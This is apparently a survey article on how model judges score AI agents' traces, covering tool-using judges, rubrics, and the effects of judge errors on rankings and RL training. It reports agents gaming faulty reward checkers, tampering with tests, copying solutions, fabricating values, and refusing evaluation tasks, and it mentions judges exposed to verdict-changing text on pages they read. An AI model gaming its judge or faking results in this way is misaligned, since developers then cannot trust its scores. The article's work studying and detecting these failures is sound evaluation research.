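A judge can have tools and still lack access to the environment. When *VeriCUA* works from a recording, it gives no verdict on requirements for which the recording has no evidence. The model judge in *OpenComputer* also had only a recording to search. It read the agent's reasoning and actions, picked the steps most likely to contain evidence, and opened their screenshots, and it could retrieve more. It still agreed with people less often than code did, partly because some results never appear on screen all at once, such as a long log in a terminal window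 that shows only the last part.

You et al. also warn about safety and privacy. A judge that browses the web may open a page containing text designed to change its verdict, and one that can edit a database may damage the system it is checking. VeriCUA limits the second risk by never writing to the environment. A judge that keeps notes for later cases may store customers' data, apply one user's standards to another, or preserve an early mistake. You et al. note that the memory component in the judge built by Zhuge et al. brought little benefit and may have spread errors.

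### Reference answers

A reference answer adds no evidence about what the agent did. It gives the judge something to compare that evidence with.

*AgentJudgeBench* (Verma, Saha and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect on 3,808 synthetic business workflows. In each one, an agent reads a request, chooses from a set of 8 to 19 tools, and writes out the calls it would make. The reference answer has two to five calls. No tool runs, so the judge sees the planned calls but no tool outputs. Each request has easy, medium and hard versions. The hard version is vaguer but has the same reference answer.

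A program compares the plan with the reference and gives it four scores from 0 to 1, for the choice of tools, the argument names, the order of calls, and how many of the required tools appear. A judge gives the same four scores as 0, 0.5 or 1, either with or without the reference. If *p* is the program's score and *ℓ* is the judge's, then

alignment = 100 × average of (1 − |*p* − *ℓ*|)

Alignment measures how close the two sets of scores are, so 80% alignment doesn't mean that 80% of the judge's verdicts were right.

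Verma and colleagues report that on hard requests without the reference, six judges, from a 20-billion-parameter open model to GPT-5.4, converged on 77% to 82%. They describe this as a structural ceiling that a larger model can't overcome. Averaged over the five agents, all six judges fall between 77.9% and 79.7%, so size made little difference.

One possible reason is that judges can work out only so much. Another is that the prompt without a reference makes 1 the default score. If a judge always gives 1, its alignment equals the average of *p*, which is the agent's own score. The table compares that baseline with the six judges' alignment on hard requests.

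| Agent model | Full marks for every plan | Judges without reference | Judges with reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 65.5% | 69.0–73.3% | 73.4–77.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.4% | 75.9–79.0% | 78.7–84.1% |
| Qwen3 32B | 80.0% | 81.1–81.7% | 78.1–84.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84.5% | 83.3–84.6% | 82.2–87.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.9% | 78.4–81.2% | 77.6–81.4% |

On Llama 3.3 70B's plans, the best judge without a reference did no better than a baseline judge that gave every plan full marks. On Qwen3 32B's plans, the best judge beat that baseline by less than two points. Much of the convergence could therefore come from judges giving similar, mostly high scores. Verma and colleagues also tried a default of 0.5, which raised alignment by 4 to 6 points for the two weakest agents but by no more than 1 point for the other three. The default is probably not the only reason for the high scores, but alignment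 this close to the baseline is little evidence that the judges were finding mistakes.

On hard requests, supplying the reference raised average alignment by about 4.5 points for QwQ-32B and GPT-OSS-120B and by about 1 point for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4. Across all difficulty levels, it lowered GPT-5.4's alignment by 1.5 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro's by 3.9.

Verma and colleagues attribute these losses to "over-anchoring", or relying too heavily on the reference. They tested this by giving judges a reference from a different task. On hard requests, Gemini's alignment was 78.9% with either the right or the wrong reference, and 84.6% with none. But a judge that closely compared a plan with the wrong reference would reject almost every call, so its alignment would be much lower than with the right one. The result fits better with a judge that becomes stricter when given a reference but makes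 little use of its content.

QwQ's alignment in the same test was between 84.4% and 84.6% in all three conditions, which suggests that it gained nothing from the right reference. But in the main results, for the same agent and difficulty, its alignment was 87.5% when it had the right reference. Without an explanation for that difference, we can't tell from the test how much QwQ used the reference.

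### Matching a program and matching people

Measuring judges by their alignment with the program can also reward the wrong behaviour. In one of Verma and colleagues' examples, a user asks whether a card payment looks unusual. The reference checks the time of the payment, then the amount, then combines the two results. The agent checks the amount first. The order of the first two calls makes no difference, but the program gives the agent's plan 0.33 for order because only one call is in the expected position. QwQ gave it 1, which is more sensible, but this lowered its alignment with the program. The program also checks argument names but not their values, so a judge that penalised a wrong account number would lose alignment too.

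To compare the program with people, the researchers had an annotator review its four scores on each of 120 hard records. The annotator agreed with 92.7% of the 480 scores but only 82.5% of those for argument names, mostly because the program penalised extra arguments that the tool allows. Each record had one annotator, who could see the program's score before deciding, so the true disagreement may be larger.

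Verma and colleagues then compared the judges with the annotator's corrected scores:

| Judge, with reference | Alignment with program | Alignment with annotator |
|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 82.9% | 74.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 82.2% | 79.4% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 79.0% | 70.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 78.7% | 71.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.3% | 68.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 78.1% | 74.5% |

QwQ drops from first to third, and Claude rises from last to second, but this ranking is hard to trust. The annotator changed 35 of the 480 scores. Even if a judge lost a full point for each change, its alignment could fall by at most 7.3 percentage points. Four of the six judges fell by more than that, so the calculation or its description probably contains an error. The card payment example is better evidence that the two standards differ than the size of the gap in this table.

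### Rubrics learned from labelled runs

A better rubric changes how the judge interprets evidence it already has. Verma and colleagues found that when one judge had the reference, asking for the four scores separately, with criteria for each, raised its alignment by 4.8 to 6.5 points over a free-form prompt. With a different judge and agent, this raised alignment by 3.9 points on easy requests, but the free-form prompt did slightly better on hard ones. Turning QwQ's reasoning on or off changed its alignment by at most 0.3 points.

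Someone usually writes the rubric by hand. Quinn, Dylan and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation*, instead had a model learn one from runs with known outcomes. Their system, RubricForge, targets over-crediting, which is when a judge passes a failed run because the agent's account sounds convincing. It starts with a generic rubric and improves it in a loop:

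1. The judge scores a small batch of labelled runs with the current rubric.
2. A model receives the runs that the judge got wrong, along with their true outcomes, and rewrites the rubric. It has to describe evidence visible in the trace.
3. The system tests the new rubric on a separate set of labelled runs.
4. After about 200 judging calls, it keeps the rubric that agreed best with the outcomes in that set.

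The judge then scores each new run in a single call, without access to the environment. The five criteria in the τ-bench rubric require the agent to authenticate the customer, verify the order, fulfil the request with the customer's explicit confirmation, avoid tool errors and communicate clearly. A developer can read and edit the criteria, which is an advantage over retraining the judge.

Learning this rubric used 111 labelled runs, 16 of them successes. Quinn and colleagues then tested it on 62 more, with Qwen2.5 7B as both the agent and the judge:

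| Judge | Failed runs passed | Successful runs passed | Overall agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic rubric | 9 of 52 | 2 of 10 | 73% |
| Generic rubric plus four labelled examples | 17 of 52 | 3 of 10 | 61% |
| Learned rubric | 6 of 52 | 2 of 10 | 77% |
| Always "fail" | 0 of 52 | 0 of 10 | 84% |

The learned rubric cut false positives by a third, although the paper describes the reduction as "about half". That reduction is three runs, too few to rule out chance (*p* = 0.248). On WebShop, a simulated shopping site, false positives fell only from 23 to 22 out of 47 failures.

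The three runs are at least the kind that RubricForge should catch. In one, a booking tool returned "payment amount does not add up", but the agent told the customer it had made the booking. The generic judge accepted the run, but the judge rejected it when given the learned rubric.

But greater strictness alone could produce the same numbers. The generic judge passed 11 runs, two of them real successes. Changing three of those passes to failures at random would still leave both successes as passes about half the time. Even with the learned rubric, six of the judge's eight passes were wrong, and its AUROC was 0.485, no better than guessing. A 7B model may be too weak for the task, and the experiment can't show whether a stronger judge would benefit more.

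Careful design by hand can achieve much more, but it takes a lot of work. Rosset and colleagues report that their verifier for web agents had a false-positive rate near zero, compared with at least 45% and 22% for two earlier judges. One expert spent three weeks and ran 32 experiments to build it. An automated research agent reached 70% of the expert's quality in about a day, but missed some of the strategies needed to match the expert.

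### Choosing between the remedies

Which remedy is useful depends on why the judge is making mistakes:

| Problem | Tools | Reference answer | Rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| A refund tool returns "OK", but no money moves | Can reveal the failure if the judge can query the payment record | Gives the expected result, but not what happened | Can't reveal it |
| The agent gives a plausible but wrong figure, copied from a faulty source | May find a better source | Reveals the error directly | Can't supply the right figure |
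| The trace contains an error message, but the agent reports success | Unnecessary, as the evidence is already there | Usually unnecessary | Can direct the judge to the message |
| The agent succeeds by an unexpected route | Can confirm the result | May lead the judge to reject it | Can tell the judge to accept other routes |

Of tools, reference answers and rubrics, only tools can add evidence about what the agent did. A reference answer adds information about what should have happened. In the refund-desk experiment, no instruction made up for steps that the judge couldn't see, which limits what any rubric can achieve.

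The remedies can also be combined. The judge that passed the duplicate files had used its tools well and had all the evidence it needed, so a rubric stating whether one copy should stay behind would have helped more than another tool call.

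## Effects of judge errors on rankings and training

Developers usually add up many verdicts to rank agents, or use many verdicts as training rewards, so the harm a judge does depends on how its errors combine. In August 2026, *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* examined how judges' errors affect both rankings and training, using the phone agent traces in MobileJudgeBench.

### Thirty judges of phone agents

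MobileJudgeBench has 931 traces from four agents, which attempted 289 tasks in 59 Android apps. The tasks come from six existing benchmarks. Human reviewers labelled 492 runs as successes and 439 as failures. The researchers combined six judging methods with five judge models to make 30 judges, and measured how often each one matched the human labels:

| Judge model | AndroidArena | A3, last screen | A3, subgoals | SPA-Bench | AgentRewardBench | Simple judge |
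|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 84.6% | 81.5% | 80.0% | 80.1% | 84.9% | 85.7% |
| GPT-5-mini | 88.2% | 76.4% | 78.1% | 90.6% | 82.8% | 90.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 87.7% | 83.8% | 83.7% | 89.8% | 89.3% | 90.9% |
| GLM-4.6V | 83.9% | 78.1% | 81.9% | 82.2% | 86.1% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79.0% | 78.4% | 81.3% | 84.7% | 87.2% | 86.0% |

The first five methods come from earlier benchmarks. SPA-Bench's method shows the judge every screenshot, with a red dot where the agent tapped, while AndroidArena's relies mostly on text. The simple judge, which the researchers wrote as a baseline, reads the agent's actions and up to 48 reduced screenshots, but not the agent's reasoning.

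Accuracy ranged from 76% to 91%, and no method was the most accurate with every model. The simple judge was significantly more accurate than a purpose-built method in 15 of 25 comparisons using the same model, and significantly less accurate in none. With GPT-5-mini, the simple judge used about 3,500 tokens per trace, while SPA-Bench's method used 21,900 and was almost equally accurate. The comparison wasn't entirely even, because the researchers tried several settings of the simple judge on these same traces and had to leave out a stage of SPA-Bench's method that works only on its own tasks. Even so, the results give a developer little reason to start with an elaborate design.

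Adding screenshots improved accuracy more than adding the other inputs the researchers tested. With GPT-5-mini, the simple judge's accuracy was 83.8% with only the last screenshot, 89.6% with up to eight, and 90.8% with up to 48. In a version with three full-size screenshots, adding the agent's reasoning raised accuracy by less than two points, and adding an outline of the screen's elements made no clear difference.

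Allowing 192 screenshots, each shrunk further to keep the total size the same, lowered the judge's accuracy by three to four points. The drop was mostly due to blur, because only 12 of the traces have more than 48 screenshots and the judge saw nearly the same images with a quarter of the pixels.

Two of the judge models, GPT-5-mini and Qwen2.5-VL, had also served as agents, so they could be tested for self-preference. Averaged over the six methods, GPT-5-mini passed 23.3% of its own failed runs and 8.7% of other agents' failed runs, a gap of 14.6 points. The gap was mostly because GPT-5-mini's failures were harder to spot, since the published figures imply that the other four judge models had an average gap of about 12.5 points on the same runs. The remaining 2.1 points could be chance. Qwen2.5-VL was 8.8 points harsher on its own failures than the same comparison would predict.

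With the simple prompt, GPT-5-mini passed 21 of its own 56 failed runs, an excess of 11 points after the same correction. This is weak evidence of self-preference, since the confidence interval runs from 0.8 to 21 points.

### How errors change a ranking

A judge can make many mistakes and still rank agents correctly. Suppose it has the same recall and the same false-positive rate (FPR) for every agent. An agent with a true success rate of *h* will then have an expected pass rate of

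pass rate = FPR + (recall − FPR) × *h*

If a judge has 90% recall and a 10% FPR, agents that succeed on 30% and 50% of tasks get pass rates of 34% and 50%. The order stays the same, but the gap shrinks from 20 points to 16 because it is multiplied by recall minus FPR, which is 0.8 here. This multiplier is called Youden's index, or *J*. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that can't distinguish successes from failures. Agents change places only if the judge's error rates differ between them or if chance errors outweigh a small gap.

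The researchers treated each agent's results on each benchmark as a separate entry, which gave 24 entries to rank. They compared each judge's ranking with the human one using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when two orders are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. For 23 of the 30 judges, this ranking fidelity was at least 0.90. They then calculated a second correlation across the 30 judges, to find which measures of judge quality went with a faithful ranking:

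| Measure of the judge | Correlation with ranking fidelity | Correlation with error in success rates |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.90 | −0.72 |
| Accuracy | 0.89 | −0.77 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.87 | −0.79 |
| Recall | 0.74 | −0.33 |
| Precision | 0.00 | −0.22 |

A judge needs both high precision and high recall to get a high F1. One judge with 92.3% precision but 63.8% recall had an F1 of only 75.5%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the judge's accuracy on successes and its accuracy on failures, which equals (1 + *J*) / 2. The top three measures are too close to rank.

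Precision did not predict ranking fidelity, partly because many high-precision judges rejected a lot of real successes. AndroidArena's method with Claude had 91.1% precision but the worst ranking fidelity, 0.69. SPA-Bench's method with Qwen had the lowest precision, 73.3%, and a fidelity of 0.92. False positives still distort the measured success rates. Two judges with about 95% recall both had a ranking fidelity of 0.96, but the one with 88% precision had an average error of 5 points in agents' success rates, and the one with 80% precision had an average error of 10 points.

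The paper reports that differences between judges shifted rankings by up to 13 places in a list of 24. Seven of the entries have human-labelled success rates between 49% and 54%, so small changes can move an entry several places. The UI-TARS agent, for example, succeeded on 10 of its 20 AndroidLab tasks, and one more pass would lift it above the other six. Rerunning a judge can cause changes of that size. When the researchers ran the simple judge three times on 100 traces, its verdict changed on six of them with GPT-5-mini and four with Gemini. On AgentRewardBench, agents with similar success rates also changed places depending on whether experts or rules scored them.

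### Judge verdicts as training rewards

In reinforcement learning, an agent attempts tasks and receives a reward for each attempt, and training makes well-rewarded behaviour more likely. A common method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), has the agent attempt the same task several times. Each attempt *i* gets an advantage

*Aᵢ* = (*rᵢ* − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

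where *rᵢ* is 1 if the judge passes the attempt and 0 if it doesn't. Training then favours the actions in attempts with a positive advantage.

On tasks that an agent usually fails, false positives are a greater danger to training than false negatives. Suppose the agent fails all eight attempts at a task. A correct judge gives eight zeros, and the agent learns nothing. If the judge wrongly passes one attempt, that attempt gets an advantage of about +2.6 and the others get about −0.4, so training pushes the agent towards a failure. If the agent instead succeeds once and the judge misses it, the rewards are all zero again, and the agent loses only a chance to learn. On easy tasks, false negatives can do damage similar to that of false positives, because rejecting one of eight successes pushes the agent away from a correct run.

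MobileJudgeBench used GRPO to train a 7B phone agent on easy tasks from AndroidWorld, one of the six benchmarks. It compared four rewards, with all other settings the same. One reward came from AndroidWorld's own rule-based checker, which inspects the phone's state, and the other three came from the simple judge, run with a different model each time. The rule-based checker then scored all the trained agents. The error counts below are implied by the published rates and cover 205 labelled AndroidWorld traces.

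| Reward | Accuracy | Failed runs passed | Successful runs rejected | Success on easy tasks, best checkpoint | Success on all tasks, final checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checker | 94.6% | 1 of 127 | 10 of 78 | 54.6% | 36.8% |
| GPT-5-mini judge | 92.2% | 11 of 127 | 5 of 78 | 45.4% | 30.2% |
| GPT-5.2 judge | 88.8% | 4 of 127 | 19 of 78 | 42.6% | 25.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL judge | 88.8% | 18 of 127 | 5 of 78 | 39.9% | 25.9% |

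More accurate rewards produced better agents. The rule-based result is best treated as an upper limit, though, because the same checker supplied both the reward and the final score. An agent trained with that checker could learn its quirks as well as the tasks.

GPT-5.2 and Qwen made the same number of errors as judges, but GPT-5.2 leaned toward false negatives and Qwen toward false positives. The agent trained on GPT-5.2's verdicts scored 2.7 points higher on the easy tasks than the one trained on Qwen's, which fits the idea that false positives do more harm. The researchers call this result only suggestive because it depends on using each agent's best checkpoint (a version saved during training). At the final checkpoint, the two agents tied on the full set of tasks. The reported computing time also implies only one training run per reward, so the three random seeds reflect variation in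 testing, not in training.

The error counts add a little support. *J* is 0.79 for the Qwen judge and 0.72 for GPT-5.2, so if only *J* mattered, training on Qwen's verdicts should have produced the better agent. It didn't, but with one run each this could easily be chance.

Another paper titled *VeriCUA*, not the one discussed earlier, provides a second comparison in which only the reward varies. It trained a judge to decide what to check on a computer after a run and when to stop. On desktop tasks, this raised the judge's agreement with coded checks from 73.7% to 82.0%. The judge was then used to train an agent. Each agent had four tries per task, and one success counted as solving it. The agent trained with this judge solved 3.2 percentage points more tasks (about 9 of 280) than an agent trained with a judge that lacked this training. The effect is small but in the same direction as in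 MobileJudgeBench.

### Errors that an agent can exploit

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what happens under GRPO if a judge's errors are random. Let *p* be the probability that the model gives a bad answer. It changes at the rate

d*p*/d*t* = −η × *J* × *p*²(1 − *p*)² / σ(*p*)

where η is the learning rate and σ(*p*) is the standard deviation of the rewards. Only *J* can change the sign. If *J* is above zero, bad answers become rarer, and a noisier judge mainly slows this down. If *J* is zero the model doesn't improve, and if *J* is negative it gets worse. By this theory, every judge on MobileJudgeBench is good enough to train an agent eventually.

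Training also appears to tolerate some random errors. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained an 8B model to write code and reversed all the verdicts in randomly chosen groups of attempts. Reversing 20% of the groups lowered the score by less than a point on average, though the confidence intervals allow larger losses. The correct groups outnumbered the reversed ones, so training still improved the model overall. When a 30B model judged the code instead of real tests, the best score was 0.871, compared with 0.900 for the tests. With a 4B judge it was 0.704, still well above the untrained model's 0.487.

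A judge's errors usually follow patterns, and an agent can learn them. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models on arithmetic, starting with a correct checker and adding one fault to it at a time. When the checker passed any answer containing the word "python", the model learned to write code-like text with an arbitrary number as its output, and its real accuracy fell almost to zero. When the word was "Certainly", the model mostly kept reasoning correctly but stopped improving too early.

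Systematic false negatives did much less harm. Egashira and colleagues also tested a checker that rejected every answer in English, so nearly all correct answers failed at first. One model learned to answer in Chinese and kept improving.

The error rate at the start of training did not predict the outcome well. A checker that accepted wrong answers slightly above or below the right one stalled training. A checker that accepted them on only one side gave fewer false positives at first but led to worse final results, probably because training then pushed the model's answers in one direction.

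Faults like these also occur without anyone planting them. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of faulty rewards. In one, a model judge tended to accept answers with a generic opening, and by the end of training, 94% of the trained model's outputs were just "Thought Process:". Most of the studies involve mathematics, and Gupta and Joshi write that training studies of agentic verification don't yet exist. The phone and desktop experiments are counterexamples, but neither reports whether the agents learned to exploit their judges.

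### Strict and lenient judges

The errors on MobileJudgeBench follow patterns. With GPT-5-mini, at least four of the five purpose-built methods gave the wrong verdict on 48 traces, 30 of which were successes that the judges rejected. With Qwen, there were 78 such traces, 71 of which were failures that the judges passed.

GPT-5-mini's most common mistake was relying too much on the last screenshot. In one run, the agent created the required folder and then moved to another screen, and the judges missed the earlier evidence. Qwen often overlooked a condition in the task or accepted partial work. For example, it passed a run in which the agent typed a note but never saved it. An agent trained on such verdicts could learn to skip saving.

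How strict a judge is depends on the prompt as well as the model. GPT-5-mini was strict under the other methods but lenient with the simple prompt, wrongly passing about 62 failed runs and rejecting only about 24 successes. A developer therefore has to measure errors for the exact combination of model and prompt.

Voting can make a judge stricter. The table shows the effect of requiring different numbers of the six methods to vote "success", with GPT-5-mini as the judge model:

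| Votes required | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 6 | 90.0% | 93.3% |
| 4 of 6 | 92.6% | 84.1% |
| 5 of 6 | 95.1% | 67.4% |

Requiring five votes instead of three removes about two thirds of the false positives but also loses more than a quarter of the real successes. The balanced three-vote setting suits a leaderboard, and the strict five-vote setting may suit training, although the researchers didn't train an agent on voted verdicts. Running all six methods takes about 59,000 tokens per trace, and requiring three votes gives an F1 no higher than the simple judge's. The simple judge's stated confidence can't replace the votes, because it was "high" for at least 95% of verdicts with every model.

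Another way to be strict is to let the judge decline to answer and count that as a failure. The earlier *VeriCUA* paper, on verification as exploration, notes that this can lower recall but adds no false positives.

*BlueLM-GUI Technical Report* (2026) describes training a phone agent with a stricter reward. The judge had originally passed a run if it met any one of several conditions. The developers changed it to require every condition and to assess each run five times, and the agent's success rate rose from 72.5% to 77.4%. The report attributes the gain to more accurate measurement of the same goal. Because the developers made both changes together, the result can't show how much each contributed.

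### Is a check on 100 traces enough?

Yue, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ParaAgent*, published a more typical validation in September. They trained a 4B agent to find and use tools in a simulated environment, with a 235B model as the judge. It reads the request, the tool results and the final answer, then gives three verdicts:

- **Quality:** whether the answer completes everything the user asked for.
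- **Faithfulness (groundedness):** whether the tool results support the answer's claims.
- **Utility:** whether the tool results contain enough evidence for the task.

An answer that passes all three checks receives a reward of 1.5. One that fails faithfulness receives at most 0, and the lowest reward is −0.5. The training signal also includes smaller rewards for using the right tools and planning correctly.

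Yue and colleagues compared their judge with human labels on 100 traces. It agreed on 89% of quality verdicts, 83% of faithfulness verdicts and 81% of utility verdicts. This is too little evidence for their conclusion that the judge provides a reliable reward. The full reward depends on all three verdicts, and given the published rates, all three could be right on anywhere from 53% to 81% of traces, or about 60% if the errors were independent. Some wrong combinations earn the same reward as the right one, so the reward may be correct more often.

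The paper also gives no false-positive rate and doesn't report how many of its 100 "gold" traces the annotators passed. If they passed 85 on faithfulness, a judge that always answered "yes" would agree with them 85% of the time, more often than the real judge did. A fixed sample also can't show what happens once the agent starts to adapt to the judge. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring false positives and false negatives on the trained model's outputs at the start and end of training, and tracking a trusted reward alongside the one used for training.

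ParaAgent's test results show why a separate measure is useful. Reinforcement learning raised the agent's success on ToolBench, where another model judge scores the answers, from 31.9% to 49.7%. The agent also clearly improved on API-Bank, where a program does the scoring. Its success there rose only from 10 to 12 tasks out of 50, but the accuracy of its tool calls rose from 43.5% to 58.0%. When the researchers combined the same rewards in the standard GRPO way, ToolBench success still rose to 47.0%, but API-Bank success fell to 7 tasks. Differences that small could be chance, and the two benchmarks contain different tasks, but a team that relied only on the model judge would not have seen the drop.

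## How working teams score traces

Teams that run agents for real users seldom rely on a model judge alone. The best evidence comes from Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, who interviewed 20 development teams and collected 306 survey responses between April and November 2025. Their main results use the 86 responses about agents in production or in a pilot. Every question was optional, though, and only 31 people answered the one about evaluation methods. They could choose several methods, and the published percentages imply these counts:

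| | Use a model judge | Don't use a model judge |
|---|---|---|
| Use human review | 12 | 11 |
| Don't use human review | 4 | 4 |

Twenty-three of the 31 (74%) used human review and 16 (52%) used a model judge. With so few answers, the true share could be anywhere from 57% to 86% for human review and from 35% to 68% for model judges.

The paper's abstract describes the 74% as agents that "depend primarily on human evaluation", but the question allowed several answers, so it can't show which method a team depends on most. Besides trace scoring, human review here includes end users who check an agent's output for correctness and may never see the steps behind it.

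Every interviewed team that used a model judge paired it with human review. The judge gave each response a confidence score, and experts checked the low-confidence cases and a random sample of the high-confidence ones. Fifteen of the 20 interviewed teams had no benchmark and relied on user feedback, monitoring and comparisons between versions of the agent. In some fields, teams also find out late whether the agent was right. A team whose agent prepares insurance requests learns of a mistake only when money is lost or a patient's approval is delayed.

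These answers are more than a year old, and many respondents probably came from the researchers' own professional networks. Newer evidence is more limited. *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026), an interview study, found that practitioners wanted automated evaluation but still relied heavily on their own intuition, user feedback and experts. The vendor LangChain surveyed a larger group of 1,300 professionals in 2024, but Pan and colleagues describe that survey as covering motivations and challenges.

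### A judge and a reviewer on the same conversations

Surveys can show how common a method is, but not how well it works. *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (2026) has some evidence on that, from two and a half years of production use. For one agent, the study compared three ways of deciding whether the agent had completed its task, using independently reviewed human labels as the reference. The published rates fit a sample of 78 conversations, 26 of them with a completed task:

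| Reviewed by | Completed tasks recognised | Uncompleted tasks passed | Agreement with reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 14 of 26 | 7 of 52 | 75.6% |
| Person alone | 19 of 26 | 18 of 52 | 67.9% |
| Both together | 20 of 26 | 8 of 52 | 82.1% |

Always answering "not completed" would have matched the reference 66.7% of the time, and people working alone matched it only slightly more often. That is a good reason not to assume that one person's judgment is correct.

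Combined review did best in both of the paper's task-completion comparisons, but in this one it got only five more conversations right than the judge. Even if combined review was right in every conversation the judge got right, a gap of five could be due to chance (*p* = 0.06). The paper cautions that it has no significance tests.

### Results that changed when someone read the traces

Some teams have corrected or discarded published scores after reading the traces. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, ran nine models on nine benchmarks, a total of 21,730 runs that cost about $40,000. They then examined 2,184 of the traces with Docent, a tool from the research organisation Transluce. Docent uses a language model to search traces for a behaviour the user describes.

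The most serious problem was in the official τ-bench agent, which gives the model a file of worked examples that included tasks from the test itself. This made the scores meaningless, and the team discarded all of them after spending about $1,000 on the runs. τ-bench's own scoring couldn't have exposed the leak because it checks the database, not what the agent read. Anyone can confirm the leak by comparing the file with the test, so the finding doesn't depend on the accuracy of Docent's judge.

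Other findings depend more on Docent. In eight AssistantBench runs, agents found the benchmark's answers online, and on CORE-Bench some agents made up plausible values instead of running the code. To test Docent, the researchers hand-checked 116 of its flags across three questions and confirmed 87%, 94% and 100% of the flags for each question, respectively. None of the questions was about shortcuts like these. The researchers also checked only flagged traces, because confirming that a long trace contains nothing of interest is much harder than checking a flag, so nobody knows how many cases Docent missed.

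A problem flagged in a failed run didn't necessarily cause the failure. Docent found that agents had broken an instruction in 67% of failed AssistantBench runs, but also in 45% of successful ones.

The CORE-Bench score that rose from 42% to 95% came from the same leaderboard. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* (Kapoor, 2025) attributes the rise to a change of agent software and to regrading by hand. Nicholas Carlini, who was not on the leaderboard team, ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, instead of the leaderboard's own agent software. That change alone raised the automatic score to 78%, and regrading raised the score to 95%.

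The automatic grader accepted a number if it fell within a range calculated from three manual runs of a paper's code. When all three runs gave the same result, the range was a single value, so the grader rejected answers that differed only in their last decimal places. Other tasks were so vague that the grader rejected answers based on valid interpretations. The team checked the agent's answers on eight affected tasks and accepted them all, then removed a ninth task because its dataset was no longer online. When the team built the benchmark, the best agents scored around 20%, and these faults were much less noticeable.

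The published counts are off by one. The leaderboard's page for *Claude Code* lists an automatic score of 77.78%, or 35 of 45 tasks. Eight more passes would leave one failure among the remaining 44 tasks, but Kapoor reports two, so one of the eight had probably passed already. More importantly, every correction favours the agent. Kapoor describes no similar check of the runs that had passed, although the team had earlier found agents making up values on this benchmark.

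In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) made a larger correction to τ-bench's airline tasks, judging 25 of the 50 to be flawed. Nine had answer keys that conflicted with the airline's policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors. When these tasks were removed, the share of tasks an agent solved in all five attempts, averaged across 13 agents, rose from 20.8% to 40.0%.

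Nearly all of that increase comes from the smaller denominator. A score of 20.8% on 50 tasks equals 10.4 solved tasks, and 40.0% on 25 tasks equals 10.0, so the agents almost never solved the removed tasks reliably. Either broken or hard tasks would produce this pattern, and the researchers began by looking for tasks with success rates below 5%.

A team at Amazon had already reviewed the same 50 tasks, and the two teams agreed on 41 of them. Removing only the 20 tasks that both teams flagged would give an average of about 34%. The original score was clearly too low, but the size of the correction depends on which team reviews the traces.

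Kirgis and colleagues also tested two model judges on this job. Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged 24 of the 25 flawed tasks along with 9 sound ones, and GPT-5 flagged 23 along with 12 sound ones. The judges are therefore useful for listing tasks that may be flawed, but a person still has to check the list. The researchers read the tasks after an automated pass, which may have biased their labels towards the models'.

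Traces can also show that a low score doesn't mean low ability. *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, covers 6,390 runs of hacking exercises by agents built on nine models. One agent refused the task in 10% of its attempts, and another set off its provider's policy filter in 30%. A pass rate counts both the same as real attempts that failed.

Cheating sometimes has only a small effect on scores. Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* (2025), searched past evaluations by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) for successes that agents had achieved by cheating. They found them in at least 0.3% of runs on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, and in 4.8% on CVE-Bench, which tests attacks on known software flaws. On the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, agents succeeded by looking up solutions in 0.1% of runs and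 by tampering with tests in 0.2%. These are shares of all runs, so on a benchmark that agents rarely solve, cheating could account for a much larger share of the successes.

Small effects like these are probably underreported, since a team that reads its traces and finds nothing wrong has little to publish. The published cases show that automatic scores can be badly wrong, but not how often they are.

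### Building a transcript scanner

*Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) brings together practices from AISI, CAISI, the evaluation group METR and others. It uses "scanner" to mean any automatic method of finding a pattern in traces, including model judges. Its examples run in Inspect Scout, an open-source tool. According to Meridian Labs' *Inspect Scout* documentation, the tool can import traces from several logging products, search them with text patterns or a model, and compare the results with human labels.

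Their main example is a scanner for refusals in hacking exercises. The researchers first read some low-scoring traces and noticed agents declining to continue. A search for words such as "dangerous" and "sorry" found a few cases but missed refusals that were worded differently. They then wrote a prompt for a model grader with four categories, ranging from an earnest attempt to a persistent refusal. In early trials the model sometimes carried on with the hacking exercise instead of grading it, so they clarified the context in the prompt.

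The scanner chose the right category for 99% of 400 labelled samples. But refusals are often explicit, and a single researcher labelled the samples. The researchers later noticed that some agents gave up by claiming the task was unsolvable, and widened one category to include this. They measured the 99% accuracy before this final revision.

Cheating is harder to define than refusal, so CAISI gives its scanner more information. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes a system in which three models each read the trace, the original score, the intended solution, and a rubric with examples of what does and doesn't count as cheating. Each model rates its confidence in any cheating it finds from 1 to 10, and CAISI counts cases with an average rating of at least 5.

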